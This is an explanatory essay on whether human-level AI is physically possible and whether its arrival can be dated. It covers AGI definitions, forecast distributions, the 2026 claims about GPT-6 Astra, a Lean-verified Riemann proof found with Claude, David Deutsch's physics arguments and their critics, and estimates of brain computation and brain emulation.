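# Whether human-level AI can be built, and whether its arrival can be dated

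## What human-level AI means and what is being asked

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across the whole range of mental work, from bookkeeping to physics, whereas a chess program matches them at only one task. Researchers have wanted to build it since the field began in the 1950s. In 2026 several prominent people said that it had arrived. Others think it is decades away, and a few doubt that a machine could ever think. People who argue about it tend to confuse whether such a machine can exist with when it will. There is also a separate question of whether anyone is in a position to say when.

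A town of ten thousand people on Mars is physically possible because no known law of physics forbids it, whatever the state of budgets or rockets. Whether it is feasible by 2050 depends on the knowledge, resources and effort people will have by then. For example, someone would have to build radiation shielding that doesn't yet exist, and governments would have to keep funding the project after it first went over budget. Whether anyone can estimate the town's founding date is a separate question about the forecaster's evidence. A person could be certain that the town is possible and confident that 2030 is too early, yet have no sensible way to choose between 2080 and 2300. An invention could also be two years away without anyone, including its inventors, having any way to know it.

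So neither a proof that physics allows human-level AI nor a proof that nobody can date its arrival would change how soon it could arrive.

### What would count

The most common term for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and it has no agreed threshold. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a small community of researchers rallied around the term in the 1990s, when the field was struggling and scientists who talked of building real thinking machines could be dismissed as cranks. Business leaders later adopted the term, and its meaning has since drifted towards something well above human ability.

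Some definitions are more exact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, counts a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same surveys include a separate question about full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation. The RAND report gives middle estimates from a single survey of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the gap suggests that the wording of the question affects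 the answers a good deal.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world rather than its resemblance to a human mind. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord places the threshold roughly where AI could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

Suppose a company builds a program that has no body but does any job a person can do at a keyboard, as well as a good employee and for less money. It meets the RAND definition or comes close, depending on how one values the work of nurses and plumbers. It doesn't meet the definition of HLMI or of full automation, because it can't change a dressing or rewire a house. It may well be transformative, since a few million copies doing research could double the pace of technological progress. If its running cost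 rose to ten times a human salary, it would no longer meet the HLMI standard even for desk work, though its abilities would be the same. The physicist David Deutsch might not call it generally intelligent at either cost, because his test is the ability to create new explanations.

### Reading a forecast

A timeline is an estimate of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A single year makes a poor timeline because it leaves out how sure the forecaster is. A probability distribution includes this by showing how likely she thinks arrival is in each period. For example, she might give a 10% chance to the years before 2030, 40% to the 2030s, 40% to the years from 2040 to 2069, and 10% to everything later, including "never".

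Her median is the date with half the counters on each side, here the start of 2040. Her 80% interval runs from 2030, with 10% of the counters before it, to 2070, with 10% after it. She therefore gives a 1 in 5 chance that the arrival falls outside those forty years. A headline that reads "expert predicts AI by 2040" would leave out nearly all of this.

The median and the most likely year are also different things. Forethought gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, who estimated when AI would at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His distribution peaks in 2028, but he puts only a 27% chance on arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. The long tail of late dates makes the median later than the peak.

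The last term is conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Suppose 2040 comes, the machine hasn't, and the forecaster with the counters has learned nothing else in the meantime. She sweeps away the 50 counters that lay before 2040. Of the 50 that remain, 40 lie before 2070. In symbols, where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

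Her chance of arrival by 2070 was 90% at the start. Given no arrival by 2040, it is 80%.

### The claims that it has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the evidence clearly shows it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", once one makes fair comparisons and stops taking humans as the measure. Their appeal to fairness has some force, because no single person can do every task either, so every human would fail the HLMI standard. But their evidence is behaviour, and two systems can produce similar answers by very different means, which matters if the means determine how each will cope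 with something new.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date earlier still. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived with those models, as he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the term was fashionable, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet and would learn better than people do from far less.

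The louder claims came in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Brockman's company sells the model and Huang's sells the chips that such models run on, so both men have a financial interest in the claim, though that doesn't make them wrong. The bigger problem, which AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) identifies, is that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

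The Society therefore compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The most striking result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which players must work out both the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize, the test's maker, uses to run every company's model. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score on its test would not prove that a system is AGI.

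Other results were less even. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but these suggest that the system does some kinds of work better than others.

Many of the proposed tests have no Astra result to compare. The AGI Society's only evidence on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, comes from earlier GPT models. A model without a body can't begin the Wozniak coffee test, in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, answered Huang with ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had drawn up. Success on eight would count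 as strong evidence of generality. The Society concedes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Without one, neither Brockman and Huang nor their critics can be shown to be right.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Two months later the argument resumed, this time over mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of it that he had found with Claude, the company's model. NDTV (2026) reported that Elon Musk took this as a sign that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was already here.

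Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks a mathematical argument step by step, instead of writing out the argument in an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians have since checked the code thoroughly. The main risk with a machine-checked proof is that it correctly proves the wrong statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, addresses this risk first. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, isolated the library's expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted the result, including some that outside programmers wrote in different programming languages.

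Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks of the proof on university machines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He used Anthropic's coding tool to run the checks, but the results came from the proof checkers, one of which shares no code with Lean's own. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

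Mathematicians don't yet have an account they can follow. The draft guide Rubinstein has posted is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding will be arduous. The Institute has not awarded the million dollars it offers for the problem.

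The proof is weaker evidence about AGI than Musk supposed. It shows a very high level of ability in one field, under the guidance of a gifted specialist. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports Alpöge as saying that he guided Claude to the right approach and that it surprised him towards the end. In September Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, had said that Astra lacked a creative spark, and the proof makes that harder to say of AI models in general. But the "general" in AGI has to describe a single system, and Claude is not Astra. The AGI Society had already warned, about a different mathematical claim from OpenAI, against crediting one system with what another has done.

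Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, disputed Musk's claim by pointing to everyday skills. He wrote that there is still no car that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Some of the replies that NDTV collected fairly point out that the 17-year-old brings 17 years of experience to the first lesson, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's objection still seems decisive against the claim that machines can now do every task, but it doesn't count against Chen and colleagues, who never claimed that.

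The proof also bears on whether the arrival of human-level AI can be dated. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had until recently expected the hypothesis to remain open until 2035, and that only a month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested people and AI together might settle it by 2050. A proof was feasible in 2026, and Tao, one of the people best placed to foresee it, did not. Yet the event was clearly defined, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it.

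### A threshold without an edge

AGI has no such edge. In Forethought, Ord compares it to a cloud around a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above. Hikers look up at the cloud and talk about how it will feel to stand inside it. Hours later they notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens and then thins. They were certainly inside the cloud for a while, and later above it, but they didn't enter it at any particular step. The idea of the cloud was still useful because it led them to rope themselves together and pack cameras, though it was most useful from the valley floor and least useful in the haze. Ord would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than Chen and colleagues do, but he grants that it is already getting misty.

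When the threshold is vague, there may be no correct year to check a forecast against. Agüera y Arcas says AGI has already arrived and the surveyed researchers put HLMI around 2047, yet they could agree on every fact about what present systems can do. Unless a date is given with its threshold, nobody can tell whether it conflicts with another date or what would show it to be wrong.

Ambiguity about what counts as human-level AI matters more when the forecast date is near. Suppose that reasonable people could disagree by up to five years about when AI reached human level. That disagreement would have mattered little for a forecast made in 1990 that ran from 2020 to 2070, but it is longer than the entire range of a forecast made in 2026 of "between 2027 and 2030".

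One can set a precise threshold by stipulation, such as completing eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks. People could then check the date it was met, but the world might change a great deal before then, or hardly at all afterwards. Ord instead chooses his threshold by its consequences, because people planning careers or policies want their work to have results before the upheaval. His threshold is still imprecise, and economists would probably confirm a doubling in the rate of technological progress only some years after it began.

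## The argument from physics that a thinking machine is possible

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, argues that known physics implies human-level AI is possible. He has two independent arguments for this, one about technology in general and one about computers.

### Forbidden or achievable

The general argument comes from Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that the newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* reproduces. He considers every conceivable transformation of physical objects. Some never happen because laws of nature forbid them, such as sending a message faster than light. Some happen by themselves, as when hydrogen collapses into stars. Others, such as turning raw materials into a radio telescope, happen only where someone or something has the requisite knowledge, which may sit in a brain or in genes.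 In steps, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that technology could never bring about some transformation, whatever anyone knew.
2. That failure would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one.
5. So if no law of nature forbids a transformation, people can achieve it given the right knowledge.

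To reach AI, one adds that no known law forbids turning sand, metal and electricity into a machine that thinks.

Deutsch made "achievable" more precise in constructor theory, his proposal to rebuild physics on statements about which transformations can be caused and which cannot. Physicists usually predict what will happen from an initial state and laws of motion. According to *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), that approach does not naturally accommodate statements about what is possible, whether or not it ever happens.

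*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) defines a constructor as anything that can cause a transformation and keep its ability to cause it again. Factories and chemical catalysts come close. A machine that runs until its battery dies doesn't qualify, though the same machine without the battery might, if charged batteries count among its supplies. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. The website Edge gives the example of heat engines, which engineers can bring ever closer to the ideal with new designs, though no real engine reaches it.

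This sense of "possible" is stricter than "it could happen". A cup of lukewarm water could in principle separate into a hot half and a cold half, since the laws of motion allow the molecules to retrace their paths. But nothing can make water do this repeatedly without some lasting change to its surroundings. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) classes such cases as allowed motions but impossible tasks. Deutsch also counts a task as impossible if the machine for it could keep working once it existed but could never be built from what occurs naturally.

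The definition is very broad in another respect. Deutsch doesn't count obstacles that exist only because people lack knowledge or wealth, which he calls parochial. A task can therefore be possible even if nothing ever performs it.

### Whether this is a tautology

Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* defends Deutsch against the obvious complaint that his conclusion is empty, since it amounts to saying that if we know how to solve a problem then we know how to solve it. The post argues that the substance lies in his claim that there are no barriers to knowledge.

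The complaint is about half right. If "the right knowledge" means whatever knowledge would be enough, and "a law of nature" includes anything that no knowledge could overcome, then the two options cover every case by definition. Deutsch comes close to granting this, since he offers the reasoning in his paper as his motivation for using "possible" to mean whatever the laws of nature don't forbid.

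The premise that every regularity has an explanation is not true by definition, though. Philosophers of science often compare two solid spheres, each a mile across, one of gold and the other of enriched uranium. As far as anyone knows, neither has ever existed. Physical law rules out the uranium sphere, because the metal would explode long before it reached that size. The gold sphere is missing only because there is too little gold and too few people want one. Deutsch can accept both cases, but he has to deny that there could be a sphere which no amount of knowledge or wealth could produce and whose absence nothing explains. "The whole thing doesn't work if there's a third possibility," he said in an interview for Edge, also called *Constructor Theory* (2012).

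The argument assumes that everything in the world has an explanation. Scientists have made progress by assuming this, but nobody has proved it. It seems a fairly safe assumption for AI, because someone who rejected it would have to believe both that machines can't think and that nothing explains why they can't.

The argument does not show when human-level AI will arrive. Deutsch's passage explicitly covers transformations that people must perform "in a given time with given resources", so it applies to the task of building a thinking machine by Friday with the computers that exist today. If those computers are powerful enough, no law of nature forbids this, since someone who already had the right program could have it running in time. By Deutsch's standard, then, human-level AI by Friday may well be possible. The reasoning is valid, but the standard applies "given the right knowledge". The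 whole difficulty is finding that knowledge, and the argument gives no basis for estimating how long that will take.

### A program for whatever a brain does

Deutsch's argument about computers begins with Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation that any other such machine could, if someone gave it a suitable program. Mathematicians generally took this as a discovery about mathematics. In a 1985 paper Deutsch turned it into a claim about the physical world, which he later restated as the principle that a computer capable of simulating any physical system is physically possible. Others call it the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the first name being that of the logician Alonzo Church. Deutsch applied it to minds in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form. His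 reasoning comes to this:

1. A brain is a physical object, and everything it does follows from the laws of physics.
2. A general-purpose computer can simulate whatever physical objects do, in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory.
3. So there is some program that would make such a computer do whatever a brain does when a person thinks.
4. A computer that did this would be thinking.
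5. So a thinking machine is possible.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about simulating physical objects. Deutsch wrote in the essay that this claim "remained a guess until the 1980s, when I proved it", but in the Edge interview he put the result more carefully, saying that a universal quantum computer can simulate any other finite physical object with arbitrary accuracy. That is a result within quantum theory, so it is as reliable as quantum theory, which physicists haven't yet reconciled with gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* also ties the question of what physical systems can compute to the foundations of physics. Deutsch himself insists that different laws of physics would make different functions computable, so a discovery in physics could in principle prove him wrong about brains, though nobody has made one.

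An ordinary computer can calculate everything that a quantum computer can, though it may take vastly longer, so the argument doesn't require anyone to build a quantum computer. Deutsch argued in Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, that people have exactly the computational power of Turing's machine. They can't have less, because anyone can work through its steps by mental arithmetic, and no known model of computation has more. On this view, a brain is the same sort of hardware as the computers that run chess engines and language models, and only the programs differ.

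The condition "given enough time and memory" is a large concession. A universal computer may need any amount of memory, so Deutsch defines its abilities as what it could do with an unlimited supply. He points out that if the memory counted as part of the machine, there would be no universal computers at all. His theorem therefore does not establish whether simulating a brain is feasible, because the simulation might fit in a warehouse or need more matter than the galaxy contains.

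The theorem also doesn't identify the program. Deutsch noticed a similar gap when he considered whether the theory of computation might be the whole of physics. Knowing that some program corresponds to each physical object, without knowing which, is like having a bank that will tell you only that "your balance is some number". Similarly, knowing that some program can think does little to help us find it, because there are about 10^2,400,000 different files one megabyte long, and the program may be longer than that.

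### The simpler argument from brains

Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) suggests that Deutsch could simply have pointed out that if a brain can think, a machine must be able to. We can tell without quantum theory that physics permits thinking things, because brains are made of ordinary matter and they think.

The brain also sets an upper limit on the physical resources that thinking requires, which universality does not. Thinking can be done in the volume of a skull, on about 20 watts of power.

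The simpler argument, from the existence of brains, doesn't show that a computer could think. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but not that a steam engine could lift itself off the ground. Perhaps brains depend on some property of living cells that silicon chips lack. The argument from universality is meant to answer this objection by showing that a computer can simulate the effects of any such property. If brains exploit some physical process that no computer can simulate, that argument fails. The argument from brains would survive, since engineers might build a device that exploited the same process. It is thus about as certain that some artificial thing could think as that people are made of matter, but showing that a program could think takes more physics.

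### Simulated storms and simulated sums

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain but denied that doing so would make it think. In 1980 he wrote that he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as nobody expects a simulated storm to leave them wet. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing a word of the language.

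Whether simulating thought is like simulating a storm depends on what one wants from the thought. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch sorts tasks by whether their inputs and outputs are physical or abstract. Rain is physical, so a simulated storm doesn't produce any. Adding 357 to 753 is abstract, so a simulated calculator that gets 1,110 has really added them. Most of what people want from human-level AI is also abstract. A proof found by a simulated mathematician would be a proof, and a firm could use simulated bookkeeping to file its tax return.

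Searle's objection therefore doesn't apply to definitions of human-level AI that concern the work a system can do, but it stands if "thinking" means having experiences. The argument from physics would then need a further premise, that a simulated brain has experiences as the original does, which current physics doesn't establish. In the 2012 essay, Deutsch replies to a different point. Searle had remarked that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems, and he suspected that the computer was only the latest such metaphor. Deutsch answers that universality isn't a metaphor because it follows from the known laws of physics. This is a fair reply to the charge of metaphor, but it doesn't answer the Chinese room argument.

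### Penrose and the limits of algorithms

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects the premise that a computer can simulate everything a brain does. He argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding is not computable, meaning that no algorithm could reproduce it.

He starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. He then supposes that a mathematician recognises mathematical truths by running some algorithm, F. Gödel's method yields a statement, G, that is true but can't be proved by F if F is consistent. The mathematician trusts her own reasoning, so she concludes that F is consistent and sees that G is true. F can't do this, so it wasn't her algorithm. Since F could have been any algorithm,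 he concludes that she isn't running one.

The weak point is her trust in her own reasoning. She can see that G is true if F is consistent, but a computer can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, she would need to know that her own methods never lead to a contradiction, and mathematicians have no such guarantee. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be plain logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. She would also need to know what F is, and if it is the combined working of her billions of neurons, she couldn't write it down. So mathematicians may still be running an algorithm that is fallible, too complicated for them to recognise as their own, or both.

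Penrose needs new physics as well. Ordinary quantum effects wouldn't be enough, because a quantum computer can calculate only what Turing's machine can. He therefore proposes an uncomputable process connected with gravity, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff locate it in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states this requires would break down in about a ten-trillionth of a second or less, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the assumptions behind that figure. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that he and most researchers in quantum computation don't find it plausible that this kind of exotic computation explains what is special about the brain, though he didn't have space to give the reasons.

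The Riemann proof that Alpöge found with Claude makes it harder to believe that mathematics at that level depends on a faculty no computer could have. It doesn't refute Penrose, who never claimed that computers can't prove hard theorems. Even if he were right, his argument would rule out only computers. He allows that people might build a genuinely intelligent device of some other kind, so in Deutsch's terms the task would still be possible.

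### The uses of a screwdriver

A more recent objection comes from biology. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that no algorithmic system can achieve AGI. Their argument rests on affordances, the opportunities that a thing offers to a creature with needs and aims. Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver, which can drive screws, open paint tins, wedge doors and, tied to a stick, spear fish. There is no complete list of its uses, because they depend on what else is around and what someone is trying to do. Nor can new uses be deduced from known ones, as knowing that a screwdriver opens paint tins doesn't tell you that it can spear fish.

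An algorithm, they say, can search the space of possibilities its designers defined very well, but it can't add to that space. Living things do add to it, because they have to keep themselves alive and so have goals of their own, which can make a stick or a stone useful in a new way.

Presumably no algorithm could list every use of a screwdriver, but no person could either. People find a new use now and then, when they need one, and a machine would only have to do the same. It is also unclear that designers fix the possibilities in the relevant sense. The designers of a language model fix its vocabulary, much as the alphabet fixes the letters in a novel, but there is no practical limit to what that vocabulary can describe. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence that software can cope with a task nobody has spelled out for it, but the evidence is weak because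 those games are small closed worlds, unlike a workshop.

Deutsch's argument is a more basic objection to the three authors' position. If an organism is a physical object and a computer can simulate any physical object, then a computer can simulate an organism that notices it could spear a fish with a screwdriver. They could reply that some of what an organism does is uncomputable, but then they need new physics, as Penrose does. Or they could reply that the simulated organism would need a body, surroundings and something at stake. That may well be true, and it would be important for how to build such a machine, but it wouldn't show that building one is impossible.

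### Why Deutsch gives no date

In the 2012 essay, Deutsch disagreed both with people who thought AGI impossible and with people who thought it imminent. He recalled that Turing had expected talk of thinking machines to be uncontroversial by 2000, and that in 1968 the novelist Arthur C. Clarke had expected such machines by 2001. He wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. A reader on LessWrong objected that the field had made important advances, such as networks for reasoning about probabilities.

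In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that AI and AGI are different projects, and illustrates this with chess. Programmers have improved chess engines since 1948 by confining them more tightly to the lines of play most likely to win. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide to play for the most interesting position, invent a different game, or refuse to play. He thinks this freedom to choose and criticise its own aims is what makes a mind general, and that people create new explanations in the same way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He concludes that to build an AGI, developers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

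Developers instead kept training programs to meet testable objectives, and the resulting systems now do research-level mathematics. Deutsch told Sana that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast and are going in a great direction, but that this direction is "almost the opposite" of the one toward AGI. He saw no sign of AGI. When his hosts asked what a sign would look like, he said it would be a published theory, not something in a machine. The theory would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with certain properties would have it.

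This is a much stronger claim than that thinking machines are possible, and his arguments from physics don't support it. The only known general intelligence evolved without a theory to guide the process. Deutsch considers whether people could evolve an AGI in a virtual environment, and he objects that it would cause vast suffering, not that it couldn't work. If evolution can produce a mind, then training might produce one before anybody understands how, so the lack of a theory is weak evidence of how far away AGI is. He could answer that evolution took billions of years and that training on a fixed objective imitates it poorly, but that is a disagreement about methods, which the universality of computation can't settle.

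Deutsch's own remarks on how far away AGI is have varied. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*, a summary of a talk he gave in Cambridge, says that AGI is inevitable, very hard, and showing no sign of being imminent. The physics argument supports only the claim that AGI is possible, and people may never build it. Deutsch also told Sana that progress in knowledge is not automatic and that many past societies destroyed themselves. Yet in 2012 he thought that the answer "cannot be all that difficult". People can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, so he reasoned that the relatively few differences between their DNA must account for this ability, and that perhaps a single idea was missing. That inference is shaky, because those differences modify an ape that already works. A short patch can transform a large program, but it is useless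 to someone who doesn't have the program. Even if he is right, the missing idea could come next spring or in three hundred years, and Deutsch regards attempts to foresee such things as prophecy.

### The test he agreed to

Deutsch has nonetheless accepted a description of what would change his mind. On 24 September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. According to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, relaying a Business Insider report, his host Mathias Döpfner asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch, its author, live from Oxford.

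Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* quotes a hypothetical case that Altman put to Deutsch. Suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. Altman asked whether that would be enough if the model could also tell the story of how it had done so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen them, but still looked like a language model producing text. Deutsch agreed that it would.

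For Deutsch, solving quantum gravity is only part of the test, and the system's story matters at least as much. This weakens Windows Central's objection that a system might solve quantum gravity and be no good at much else. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying, "How do we know that people are general intelligences? By telling their story." Human thinking, he added, is primarily a matter of choosing motivations, and a scientist has to see a problem before she can guess at an answer.

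The Riemann proof is remarkable but falls short of that standard, because the problem was already famous and Claude had Alpöge's guidance. A harder case would be a model that picked an obscure problem unprompted, solved it and gave a moving account of why it had cared. Language models learn from many memoirs and interviews in which scientists give such accounts, so a model could produce a convincing one whether or not it was true. To apply the test properly, someone would have to compare the account with a record of what the model had done.

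## What turns a possible machine into a feasible one

Deutsch's argument holds "given the right knowledge", so dating human-level AI requires asking how people would get that knowledge and what else they would need. They need computers powerful enough to run a human-level machine, and a design for the machine or at least a procedure that will produce it. They also have to get human abilities into the machine, by training it or by copying a brain, and somebody has to keep paying for the work until it succeeds.

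Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, pointed out that great algorithms can partly make up for weak hardware, and that a lot of computing power can do the same for crude algorithms. So there is no fixed amount of hardware at which human-level AI becomes feasible, though the brain gives some idea of how much would be enough.

### How much computing a brain does

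Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, also written for Open Philanthropy. He measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

The commonest way to make such an estimate is to count signals. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it affects other neurons. One multiplies the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each of them, and then by the number of operations it takes to imitate the effect. Tegmark's version assumes 10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections per neuron, one spike per second and one operation per spike:

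10^11 × 10^4 × 1 × 1 = 10^15 FLOP per second

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle's 1989 estimate was ten times as high because he assumed ten spikes per second. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's upper estimate in 2005 was 10^19, mainly because he allowed a thousand calculations per spike for whatever happens inside a neuron's branches. Carlsmith warns that agreement among such estimates means little, because they would all be wrong if spikes through synapses were the wrong thing to count.

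Other methods avoid that assumption. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs 10^9 calculations per second and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain, assuming the rest of the brain resembles the retina. Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford, calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts would allow at most about 2 × 10^22 erasures per second.

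Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough to match the human brain's performance. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He also says that neuroscientists have no consensus and that readers should treat the numbers as tentative. They are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower because a design unlike the brain might need far less computation.

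When Carlsmith wrote, a $10,000 Nvidia V100 chip performed about 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10^17. Nvidia's B200, a chip in wide use in 2026, performs about 2 × 10^15 at a precision common in training, which is twice his central estimate for a brain. A cluster of 100,000 B200s, no longer exceptionally large, performs about 2 × 10^20, or two thousand times the top of his plausible range.

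The comparison favors the chip because it leaves out memory. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so storing one byte for each would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 holds less than a fifth of a terabyte, so by this measure it takes about 500 to 5,000 chips to match one brain. Carlsmith set memory aside on purpose, but he mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

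Even 5,000 chips are a small part of a large cluster. The hardware to run a machine as capable as a brain therefore probably exists, but most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser spoke to expected software to be the bottleneck. He gave the example of a honeybee. Computers had probably matched its computing power for quite a while, but nobody knew how to build tiny robots that could fend for themselves outdoors, find their own energy and cooperate to build a home.

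### Copying a brain

If nobody can write the program a brain runs, perhaps someone could copy it. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describe how in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each one in enough detail to show the synapses. Software would trace every neuron through the images, and researchers would choose equations for how each neuron and connection behaves. A computer would then run the model, linked to a real or simulated body.

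Emulating a brain would not require the theory of general intelligence that Deutsch considers essential, but nobody yet knows which details of a brain the copy must include. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing required range from 10^15 FLOP per second for a coarse model to 10^43 for one that tracks individual molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, the consensus seemed to lie between 10^18 and 10^25. The cluster of 100,000 B200s could handle the low end of that range, but the high end would take 50,000 such clusters.

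Brain scanning has advanced a good deal since 2008. Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the American MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, along with recordings of activity in many of the same neurons. When researchers at Harvard and Google imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A human brain has roughly a million times that volume, so imaging a whole one at the same resolution would produce more than a million petabytes.

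Turning a wiring diagram into a simulation that behaves like the animal is the harder problem. More than thirty years after the worm's wiring diagram appeared, Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that acted like the real one across a wide range of conditions. The diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly each affects the next. In 2023 a group at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that signals often did not travel as expected from the diagram, partly because some signals pass as chemicals through the space between cells.

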